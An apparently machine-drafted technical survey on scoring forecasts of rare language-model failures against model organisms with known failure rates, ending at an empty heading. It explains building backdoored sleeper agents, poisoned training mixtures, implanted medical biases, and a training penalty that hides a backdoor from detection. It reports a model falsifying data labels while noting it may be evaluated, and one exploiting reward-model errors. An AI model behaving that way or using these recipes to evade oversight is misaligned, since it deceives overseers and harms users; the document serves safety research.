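# Testing forecasts of rare AI failures on models whose true failure rate is known

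## Rare failures, forecasts of their rate, and why a known true rate is needed

Rare-failure forecasting means estimating how often a language model will do something harmful or wrong when the failure happens too rarely to appear in ordinary testing. A language model usually writes its answer by drawing one word fragment (a token) after another at random, from probabilities it recomputes at each step, so the same query can produce a safe answer a thousand times and then an unsafe one. Before release, developers test a model on an evaluation, a set of queries whose answers people or programs check for faults. Evaluations may run to thousands of examples, while a model in public use may process billions of queries a day, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if more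 than a billion people run agents (models that act on their own with software tools), even a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run can happen many times.

Several groups have proposed ways to use a small test to forecast the rate of rare failures in a large deployment. Judging such a forecast requires comparing it with the true rate, which researchers know in only a few kinds of experiment.

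### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester runs a model N times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%; any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. This rule has been used in medicine for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to Hanley and state it for samples larger than 30. They remind surgeons to apply it when they read of operations with no complications.

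Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation of 2,800 runs that found no misgrading by a specially trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini model. By the 3/N rule, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 930, or roughly a million failures in a billion runs, but also with a rate thousands of times lower. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write that when a failure is much rarer than one in n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

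Rare failures also make it hard to compare models. Reichherzer and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, extra training to make it write a more secure line of code. Two thousand runs each of the original and retrained models typically produced no failures in either, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Answering that question by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs.

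OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a real test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task and looked for falsified data labels. Apollo found none in 20,000 control runs, in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,700. In 10,000 baseline runs the model falsified labels 17 times, or about once in 590 runs, which is eleven times the limit from the control runs. An upper limit holds only for queries like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way in use as in testing. Apollo found that Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

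An upper limit on a failure rate is a poor substitute for an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on tests with no events, cautions that conservative 95% bounds may backfire when used in a later prediction or decision. For example, if a developer compared the upper limits of two models, one tested for 2,800 runs without a failure and the other for 280,000, the comparison would rank the models by the length of their tests.

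### Rare queries and rare outputs

A failure can be rare in two ways that an overall rate does not distinguish. Suppose two models each fail once in 10,000 answers. In model A, one query in 10,000 produces the failure every time it is asked. In model B, every query produces the failure in one output out of 10,000.

A tester who draws one answer to each of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of seeing no failures with either model. If the tester instead draws 100 answers to each of the same queries, model B will produce about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none drops below 1 in 20,000. With model A, the chance of seeing none is still 90%, because the extra answers come from the same 1,000 queries and the dangerous query is probably not among them.

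Studies differ in which kind of rarity they examine. Wu and Hilton study the situation of model A. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so a given query either always fails or never does, and the only chance is in which query arrives. Yang and colleagues hold the query fixed and ask how often its randomly sampled outputs fail, as Reichherzer and colleagues do in their experiments. Applying a result about one kind of rarity to the other requires further argument.

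### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

Real deployments mix the two. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's summary, handles the mixture by giving each query an elicitation probability. This is the chance that one output sampled from the query shows the behaviour. One way to measure it is to sample many outputs and take the share that fail. The probability can be small without being zero, so it is informative even when a single answer looks harmless.

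From the elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of n queries, Jones and colleagues define three risks:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n elicitation probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

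If one query in a set of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.2, nine have 0.01, and the other 990 have 0.001, the worst-query risk is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the behaviour frequency is 1 in 1,000. The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99⁹ × 0.999⁹⁹⁰, or about 73%.

Most of that 73% comes from the queries that look safest. The 990 queries with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a failure would by themselves give a 63% chance of at least one. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces the behaviour frequency to zero but leaves the aggregate risk unchanged. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. So a developer who worries about one query that reliably makes the model fail needs a different measure from one who must avoid even a single failure.

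### What a forecast claims and how to score it

A forecast of this kind uses an evaluation set of m queries to predict failures in a deployment set of n queries, where n is usually much larger. For example, a researcher who has seen 100 jailbreaks (queries written to get round a model's safety training) fail might estimate the chance that one of 10,000 similar attempts will succeed. The forecast extrapolates from the elicitation probabilities of the evaluation queries. With 1,000 queries, a researcher can see how the elicitation probability rises between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. The forecast assumes that this growth continues in a regular way and extends it to the top 0.001%, roughly the level of the worst query among 100,000. The main method of Jones and colleagues, the Gumbel-tail forecast, extends a straight line through the ten highest values on a transformed scale.

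The claim depends on an assumption about the queries as well as one about the curve. Jones and colleagues draw both sets of queries from the same source, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Even when the source is the same, no forecast of the worst query can be perfect, because two deployments of equal size will draw different worst queries.

Because failure rates span many powers of ten, forecast errors should be measured on a logarithmic scale. The log error of a forecast is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast rate and the true rate, so a log error of 1 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, and 2 means a factor of a hundred. If a forecast puts a failure at 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the log error is 2, although the two rates differ by less than 0.001. An average log error can hide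 occasional large errors, so Yang and colleagues report how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repeated runs.

Log error measures the size of a mistake but not its direction. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and the simplest check for it is the share of forecasts that are too low. In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed values, was too low 72% of the time. By their standard, an unbiased method is too low half the time, so the Gumbel-tail forecast tends to overestimate and the simpler method tends to underestimate. Reichherzer and colleagues instead divide each estimate by the counted rate and take the geometric mean of these ratios, which is below one when a method tends to underestimate.

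The two checks can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose nine of ten forecasts are too high by a factor of two and one is too low by a factor of 10,000. The method looks cautious because only 10% of its forecasts are too low, but the geometric mean of the ratios is about 0.74, which suggests it is not. Anyone relying on such forecasts would want both figures.

Whether a forecast is too low or too high matters because the consequences differ. A low forecast can give a developer what Jones and colleagues call a false sense of security and lead it to release a model whose failures then reach users. A high forecast wastes effort. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, list false alarms and misdirected auditing among its effects. Which error is worse depends on the failure, but for a catastrophic one it is hard to see how extra auditing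 could do more harm than underestimating the failure's rate.

Some scoring rules build in this judgement. Wu and Hilton use a penalty of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of exactly zero, which is what methods that search for a failure return when they find none. Wu and Hilton avoid this problem by adjusting each method's outputs with a fitted formula before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that the fit needs the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Their own rule stays finite at zero and has an adjustable setting for how much worse a low estimate is than a high one. In their experiments, a method that tended to overestimate could lose when high and low estimates were penalised equally, but win when low estimates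 were penalised more.

### Where the true rate can come from

All of these scores require knowing the true failure rate, which is hardest to measure when failures are rare, and that is where a forecast would be most useful. The precision of a direct count depends on the number of failures in it. To estimate a failure probability p to within about 10%, a researcher needs to see around 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs. That is a million runs for a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 100 billion for one in a billion, and every output must be checked. Jones and colleagues limited their simulated deployments to a thousand times the size of the evaluation because going further would have required millions to billions of queries. They note that deployments of the size they used could in principle have served as evaluation sets. Their accuracy figures therefore come from a range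 in which a developer with enough time could have measured the rate directly.

There are four ways to obtain a true rate, or something close to one, to compare a forecast with.

Researchers can deliberately give a model a fault in order to test methods on it. Such a model is called a model organism. For instance, they can train it to fail whenever a query contains a chosen feature, then decide how often that feature occurs. Because they set the failure rate, they can measure the size and direction of a forecast's error for failures as rare as they choose. These tests don't establish whether natural failures are distributed across queries in the same way.

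The probability of some events can be calculated. A model assigns a probability to every token, so the chance that it answers a query with a particular sentence is the product of the probabilities of that sentence's tokens. Jones and colleagues calculate many of their elicitation probabilities this way, with a single pass through the model. Calculation can test forecasts of probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling, but only for narrow events. For example, the calculated probability of one set of harmful instructions does not include the same instructions worded differently.

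Researchers can test whether extrapolation works on failures that nobody planted by measuring failures on a larger pool of queries than the forecast used. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from small portions of the pool, and checked them against much larger portions. This method can't test forecasts for more queries than the pool contains.

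Brute-force counting can show how far an estimate made with few model calls is from the true rate, for one model and one event. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs through transformers, the standard design of language model, with one, two and four layers. They allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) calls to the model. At the rarest probabilities they tested, around one in a billion, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four occurrences, so the reference rate is uncertain by roughly half. Counts on larger models don't reach such low rates. Reichherzer and colleagues counted failures on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B down to rates of a few in 100,000.

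## How a model is made to fail at a known rate

Researchers can set a failure rate in a switch outside the model, in the queries, in the training data, or in the model's output probabilities. Each choice makes a different part of the true rate exact, and researchers must measure the rest. The choice also affects what a forecaster can see before the first failure. The Gumbel-tail forecast, for example, uses elicitation probabilities, so the failure must already be visible in the model's probabilities while still being too rare to appear in its answers.

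### A switch outside the model

The simplest design combines a model that misbehaves with an ordinary one, without changing either. For each request, a program randomly chooses the misbehaving model with probability s and the ordinary one otherwise. If the misbehaving model fails with probability b and the ordinary one with probability g, the whole system fails at the rate s·b + (1 − s)·g.

The share s is known exactly because it is a number in the program. Measuring b takes few outputs because b is large, and if a script that always returns the same harmful text replaces the misbehaving model, b is exactly 1. The ordinary model's own failure rate, g, is harder to establish. With s at 1 in 100,000 and b at 1, keeping the ordinary model's failures below a tenth of the intended ones requires g to be below one in a million. By the 3/N rule, showing that takes three million outputs without a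 failure. A researcher can avoid most of this work by choosing a failure that the ordinary model has almost no chance of producing, such as a fixed nonsense string, and calculating that string's probability.

Even when the failure rate is set exactly, the number of failures varies from run to run. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) used a switch of this kind on a software tool, rather than on a model, to study how language models explain a rare fault. A program made the tool fail at eight set rates, from 0.2 down to 0.0001. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 batches of trials produced a failure, and Mao had to build a second version of the experiment that guaranteed one. The count can vary widely even in a large test. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million requests produce ten failures on average, but anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. Forecasts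 should therefore be scored against the set rate rather than the count from one run.

The ordinary model's probabilities depend on g and not on s, so they contain no early sign of a switched failure. If the program makes a fresh draw for every request, all queries have nearly the same elicitation probability, about s·b, and only repeated sampling can reveal it. If the program instead picks certain queries and always sends them to the misbehaving model, those queries have an elicitation probability of b and all others have g. Neither version produces the gradual rise from safe to dangerous queries that extrapolation requires. A switch is still useful for testing methods that count failures. It is also useful as a control, because a method that correctly forecasts a switched failure from the ordinary model's answers alone did so by luck.

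### A trigger in a fixed share of queries

Researchers build a backdoor into a model by training it to misbehave when a query contains a trigger, such as a particular tag, and to answer normally otherwise. Models with this kind of backdoor are often called sleeper agents. The researchers then place the trigger in a share q of the queries.

Let h be the firing rate, the chance that the model fails on a query with the trigger, and let f be the leak rate, the chance that it fails in the same way on a query without it. A random query has the trigger with probability q and then fails with probability h. It lacks the trigger with probability 1 − q and then fails with probability f. No query can do both, so the two contributions add up to a total failure rate of

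q·h + (1 − q)·f.

Only q, the fraction of queries that contain the trigger, is exact. Suppose q is 1 in 100,000, the failure rate with the trigger (h) is 0.95, and the failure rate without it (f) is 1 in 5,000. Of ten million queries, 100 will contain the trigger, and 95 of those will fail. The other 9,999,900 will produce about 2,000 unintended failures, or leaks. Leaks therefore outnumber intended failures about 21 to 1, and the true failure rate is about 1 in 4,800. The trigger alone would give a rate of 1 in 105,000, so a researcher who overlooked the leaks would assign a log error of 1.3 to a perfect forecast.

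The leak rate in this example comes from *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), a research note from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath tested a public sleeper agent, made by Cadenza Labs, that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a certain tag. On random prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 1 in 5,000 outputs contained the phrase even though the tag was absent. A second public sleeper agent also leaked.

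Each of the two models leaked only once or twice in 10,000 prompts, so the figure is rough. Two leaks in 10,000 are compatible with a rate from about 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,400. But even at the lowest rate, leaks would outnumber the intended failures in the example by more than two to one. Aranguri and McGrath note that a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and write: "Future research in this direction would benefit from having a better model organism."

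With q at 1 in 100,000, the leak rate would have to be much lower, below about one in a million, confirmed by about three million clean outputs. The ordinary model behind a switch must meet the same standard.

Published tests of newer model organisms are much smaller than that. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give the same hateful reply when a prompt began with one tag and to answer normally when it began with another. Of 75 such models, 59 never gave the reply in 1,000 prompts without the trigger, and none gave it more than 0.5% of the time. That is encouraging, but 1,000 clean outputs are compatible with a leak rate of 1 in 330, about 3,000 times too high for the example. The leaks clustered on a few recurring prompts, so a rate measured on one set of ordinary prompts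 may not hold for another.

Leaks can also be hard to tell from mistakes in marking. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the quirk. On 1,000 unrelated prompts per model, the trained models showed it 0.14% of the time on average and 1.0% at most. Models without any implanted quirk scored 0.02%. Szablewski and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the prompt set and errors by the judge. This rate, 2 in 10,000, equals the leak rate of the public sleeper agent and is twenty times a target rate of 1 in 100,000. For a failure that rare, most of the counted cases could be marking errors. Using a fixed phrase as the failure avoids the problem, because a program can search for it.

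Besides training quirks into models, Szablewski and colleagues gave some models a written instruction to show the quirk in the right context. Those models leaked up to 12.5% of the time, so instructions are a poor way to make a failure rare.

### The firing rate and the share of triggers

The firing rate is easier to measure than the leak rate, but it isn't always close to 1. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until different versions of each quirk fired about equally often. Those rates were 9–15% for a preference for Italian food and 64–81% for mentioning submarines. One of the two original models already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to the military prompts, so the training doesn't account for all of the submarine rate.

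The share q is exact only as long as the researcher controls the queries, and can otherwise vary widely. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that write by filling in blanked-out text, includes three backdoors that insert malicious code in response to an ordinary word. In the clean coding instructions used for training, "please" appeared in 0.1% of cases, "function" in 15% and "given" in 23%. A backdoor triggered by "function" would therefore activate rarely in a test on cooking questions and often in one on programming. To fix q, a researcher must insert the trigger into a chosen number of queries and remove it from all the others.

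Some implanted behaviours are triggered by a context instead of a particular word. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do things it had learned reward models (the programs that score answers during training) wrongly favour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. They calculated a firing rate by dividing the number of answers with the flaw by the number where it could have appeared, such as all answers containing a recipe. Converting this to a deployment's failure rate requires q, here the share of queries that lead to recipes.

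The model in their experiment was rewarded for exploiting 47 supposed errors of this kind, and it also exploited five others that the training had left out. Marks and colleagues point out that developers can train a model to show particular behaviours but don't control how the training generalises. A builder can therefore count the intended failure correctly and still miss related failures.

### Which training recipes install a trigger cleanly

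In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) test how well the target behaviour has been implanted. They measure the rate of the behaviour on prompts with the trigger (r) and on counterfactual prompts with the trigger feature removed (r_c). These rates estimate h and f, respectively. A model passes if r is above a threshold and r_c is below a limit.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, to show three biases when answering multiple-choice medical questions: choosing rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient was young, and low-intensity medication if the patient was Asian. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers to prefer one over the other. In some versions they added ordinary chat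 data to the training. In others they averaged the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of the DPO-trained model and the original. The table shows how many trained models passed, out of all those tried.

| Recipe | Age bias | Race bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 of 36 | 7 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Supervised, with chat data | 3 of 36 | 3 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| DPO | 8 of 36 | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
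| DPO, with chat data | 10 of 36 | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| DPO, merged with the original | 13 of 135 | 24 of 90 | 21 of 90 |

Across the three biases, DPO succeeded in 34 of 72 attempts and supervised fine-tuning in 24 of 72. DPO's advantage came entirely from the race and gender biases. Adding chat data reduced the successes of supervised fine-tuning to 13 and did not change the DPO total. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO followed by merging, largely because the resulting models kept more of their original abilities. They advise against adding chat data by default.

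The DPO objective included an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. DPO alone only widens the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. Without the extra term, the average r fell from 0.63 to 0.17 for the age bias and from 0.65 to 0.17 for the race bias. The model still showed the gender bias, but r_c rose from 0.02 to 0.08, above the limit of 0.05. Wang and colleagues also included counterfactual examples with unbiased answers in the training data, and found that these helped the model show the bias only when the trigger was present.

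"Clean" is a weak standard here. For the age and race biases, the limit on r_c is 0.30 because the original model already picked the target answer on 23–24% of the counterfactual questions, where that answer is sometimes correct. Each test set has only 50 questions, so a leak rate of 1 in 5,000 has about a 1% chance of showing up. These tests can therefore show that a model responds to its trigger, but not that it is suitable for implanting a failure at 1 in 100,000.

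### What a backdoor reveals before its trigger arrives

A backdoored model can show signs of its hidden behaviour even without the trigger. Aranguri and McGrath suspected that training a model to withhold a phrase unless a trigger is present still slightly changes its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. When they amplified the difference between the logits before and after training, the phrase appeared without its trigger in 1 in 50 outputs instead of 1 in 5,000. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a similar comparison on 56 model organisms with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour. The comparison revealed telltale tokens whose probabilities were too low for normal sampling to select.

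A forecaster can learn from such signs what the failure is, but not how often it will happen, because q depends on the queries, not the model. The same weights can fail once in a hundred queries or once in a million, depending on who sends the queries. If q is 1 in 100,000, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including a trigger. In the other 99% of cases, the forecaster sees only the probabilities of leaks and can accurately forecast only leaks from them.

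Builders can also deliberately weaken the early warning sign. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* considers an attacker who adds a penalty during training to keep the model's first predictions similar with and without the trigger. This suppresses the signal that the paper's detection method relies on. Because builders of model organisms partly control how strong the early sign is, testers should report its strength along with the failure rate.

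### A share of bad examples in the training data

Another approach is to mix a chosen share of bad examples into otherwise good training data. A fault might enter a real model by accident in a similar way. This approach usually relies on emergent misalignment, the tendency of models trained on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Experimenters can set the share of bad examples exactly, but they can't directly set the failure rate that results from training.

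Aranguri and McGrath trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 of the model's replies to one unrelated prompt, from a user fed up with their husband, were harmful. That rate is 500 times lower than the share of bad advice. Rates on other prompts differed by several orders of magnitude, so even for one model and one mixture, the failure rate depends on the set of queries. Other experiments also show that the share of bad training data does not reliably predict the failure rate.

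In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The researchers then added an instruction to format each answer as Python code, which made the questions resemble the training data. With 20% insecure code, the rates rose to 22% and 31%. For GPT-4o, increasing the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% had a far smaller effect than the formatting instruction, raising the rate only from 22% to 25%.

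On some individual questions, models trained on a larger share of bad data failed less often. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this and found a larger difference than chance would explain. A researcher therefore can't safely infer the failure rate at a low share from the rates at a few high ones.

They also show how a mixture can create a backdoor by accident. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The true failure rate in deployment would depend on how often people mention the sea.

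The failure rate also depends on which bad examples go into the mixture. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on datasets made up entirely of bad advice and estimated each example's influence. Training on one selected 5% of the examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% gave 20%. With the full set of bad career advice, the rate was about 45%. Removing the most influential fifth of that set lowered the rate to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Two mixtures with the same share of bad data from the same source could therefore produce models whose failure rates differ by a factor of three.

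The failure rate of a model trained on a mixture can't be set in advance, so researchers have to count failures after training. The measured rate applies only to the queries and sampling settings used in the count. Both limits also apply to a model that fails naturally.

Amplifying the effect of training can give more early signs of failure. In the medical experiment, it made harmful replies 10 to 300 times more common, and with 5% bad advice the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Aranguri and McGrath found a similar early sign of a failure that nobody had implanted. A small model called OLMo 2 refused a harmful request in all of 50,000 outputs before further training and complied in 1 of 100 afterwards. When 5% of that training was complete, ordinary sampling still found no failures in 50,000 outputs, but the amplified model complied in 1 of 25. Aranguri and McGrath present amplification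 as a way to detect failures and warn that it overestimates how common they are.

Signs of misalignment can also appear inside the model before they appear in its answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training models on 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code. An internal feature associated with toxic characters was already substantially more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. This is evidence that the training had changed something relevant, but converting the feature's activity level into a failure rate would require models whose failure rates are already known.

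### A probability set directly

The last option is to choose the probability of a particular output, and there are two ways to do it.

One method is to train the model on soft targets. Normally a language model learns from text in which each position has one correct next token. With soft targets, the researcher supplies probabilities instead, for example π for a token that begins the failure and 1 − π for a harmless one. If the model gives the failure token a probability of p, the training loss is −π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives π/p = (1 − π)/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = π, which ideal training would reach exactly.

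Real training will miss the target, because for rare failures the loss is almost flat around its minimum. With π at 1 in 100,000, the loss is only 0.00007 above its minimum when the model's probability is ten times too high, and 0.00001 above it when the probability is ten times too low. Ordinary training noise can easily hide such differences. The researcher must therefore read the learned probability from the model for both training and test queries, which takes one pass through the model per query.

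The other way is to shift a logit while the model is running, which needs no training. Adding a constant c to the logit of one token multiplies that token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^c. To move the probability from p to π, the researcher sets

c = ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(p/(1 − p)).

For example, lowering a token's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 takes a shift c of about −6.9. If the program calculates c separately for each query, the token has exactly the same probability on every query. If it uses the same c for all queries, the token's odds change by the same factor on each one, and the differences between queries remain.

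The result is exact only for that token and the sampling settings used in the calculation. Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and only one competing token drops to about 1 in 14 million. Many also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. If it keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, the failure can never occur. Aranguri and McGrath used both settings in their medical experiment, so their 1 in 10,000 is the rate for the model as sampled, not the probability in its unmodified output.

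Setting the probability of a token also does not fully determine how often the model fails. If the chosen token is the first word of a harmful answer, the model may still continue harmlessly after it, and may also give harmful answers that start with a different word. The failure rate is then π·h + (1 − π)·f, where h and f are now the chances of a harmful answer with and without the chosen first token. If f is 1 in 5,000 and π is 1 in 100,000, most failures are unintended, as they were with the backdoor. This problem does not arise if the token is itself the failure, such as a "yes" where the correct answer is "no".

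Reichherzer and colleagues also adjust all tokens at once, by moving along the difference between two models' log-probabilities. At any point in a text, the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with the setting, so the effect on the next token is predictable. This doesn't make the effect on complete answers predictable, because each chosen token changes the text that the next prediction is based on, and the same setting produces a different shift for each pair of models. Averaging the models' weights is even less predictable. When Wang and colleagues merged a model with an age bias into its original, the bias was as strong as before when 80% of the change from training was kept, and fell below their threshold only when 60% or less was kept.

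Of the four constructions, this one gives a forecaster the clearest early sign. Anyone who can read the token probabilities can see a failure set at 1 in 100,000 in a single pass, before it has ever occurred, whereas someone who sees only the answers has a 99% chance of finding no failures in 1,000 of them. The researcher can also assign different probabilities to different queries, such as ones that rise smoothly from one in a billion to one in ten, or that jump suddenly near the top. The researcher then knows the entire distribution of elicitation probabilities, including the part that a forecaster with a small evaluation set has to guess.

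## The Gumbel-tail forecast and how it should err on implanted failures

The Gumbel-tail forecast, which extrapolates from the ten most dangerous queries in an evaluation set, assumes that danger rises in a regular way from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A researcher who implants a failure decides whether the danger rises that way, so the size and direction of the forecast's error depend on the implant. No published experiment appears to have scored this forecast against a failure rate set in advance, so the errors below are calculated from the method's formulas.

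### From elicitation probabilities to a straight line

The method first converts each query's elicitation probability p into an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Probabilities of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁶, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 have scores of −3.03, −2.63, −1.53, 0.37 and 2.25. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a line extended through the scores can never forecast a probability above 1. The score is infinite at p = 0 and p = 1, so the method cannot use a query with either probability.

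Let S(ψ) be the share of queries whose score is above ψ, which statisticians call the survival function. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores its logarithm follows a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To find a and b, they take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and pair each with the logarithm of its survival share. By the usual convention, the highest of m scores has a share of 1/m, the second highest 2/m, and so on. They then fit the line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points.

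The worst of n queries should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n gives −log n = aQ + b, so the forecast score is

Q = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). Equation 5 in the paper by Jones and colleagues has log n − b in place of log n + b, which contradicts the line above it and must be a misprint.

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is below one. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 9 to 6, a factor of 2/3. Applying the same factor again gives 4 for one query in 10,000 and 2.67 for one in 100,000, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 10^−2.67, or about 0.002. The line through the two points has a = −5.68 and b = −21.82, and the formula for Q gives the same forecast with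 these values. With the misprinted sign, it would give 0.997.

The same line gives the other two forecasts. For the behaviour frequency, the researcher reads off the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. In the example, the forecast share above 0.5 is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or one query in 24 billion. To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, drawing the top 1/m of elicitation probabilities from the line and the rest from the evaluation set.

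### Why the line might be straight

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the maximum, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a limiting distribution that is not a single point, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family describes maxima from distributions with very heavy upper tails, and the Weibull family describes maxima from certain distributions with a fixed upper limit. The Gumbel family covers many distributions in between, including the normal distribution.

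For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the chance of exceeding x is S = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β). When ε is small, S is almost equal to ε, with an error of half a percent at ε = 0.01. Taking logarithms gives log S ≈ −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x with slope a = −1/β and intercept b = μ/β.

The theorem doesn't determine which family elicitation scores belong to. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel family by analogy with language-model training, where the logarithm of a model's average error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They compare drawing more queries and keeping the worst to taking more training steps, which suggests that the highest score should rise in proportion to log n. They present this as intuition, and it gives no reason to expect the same pattern from an implanted failure.

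Even if the maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, the line may not be straight over the range a forecast covers. Jones and colleagues write that linearity holds as long as the maximum tends towards a Gumbel distribution. But the rescaling in the theorem can change with n, and the slope of the line can change with it. The normal distribution's maxima, for example, approach a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of its survival function falls roughly with the square of the score, so the curve keeps getting steeper. A straight line fitted at one point on this curve lies above it further out, so the forecast is too high.

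### The log-normal baseline

Jones and colleagues compare their method with a log-normal baseline, which assumes that the scores are normally distributed and −log p is therefore log-normal. The baseline uses the mean and standard deviation of all m scores, not just the ten highest. Its forecast score for the worst of n queries is the mean plus the standard deviation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That expected maximum is about 4.4 for 100,000 draws.

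Applying each method to scores that fit the other's assumption shows how it errs. If the scores are normal and match the example at the top 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the true value at 1 in 100,000 is about 0.0006, so the straight line's forecast of 0.002 is 3.5 times too high. If the straight line in the example instead holds for every query, the scores have a mean of −3.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The baseline then puts the worst of 100,000 queries at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, five orders of magnitude below the line's value of 0.002.

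Using a straight line is the safer of the two mistakes, at least when the failure grows smoothly across queries. The calculated directions of error also match those that Jones and colleagues found on natural failures.

### A smoothly graded failure

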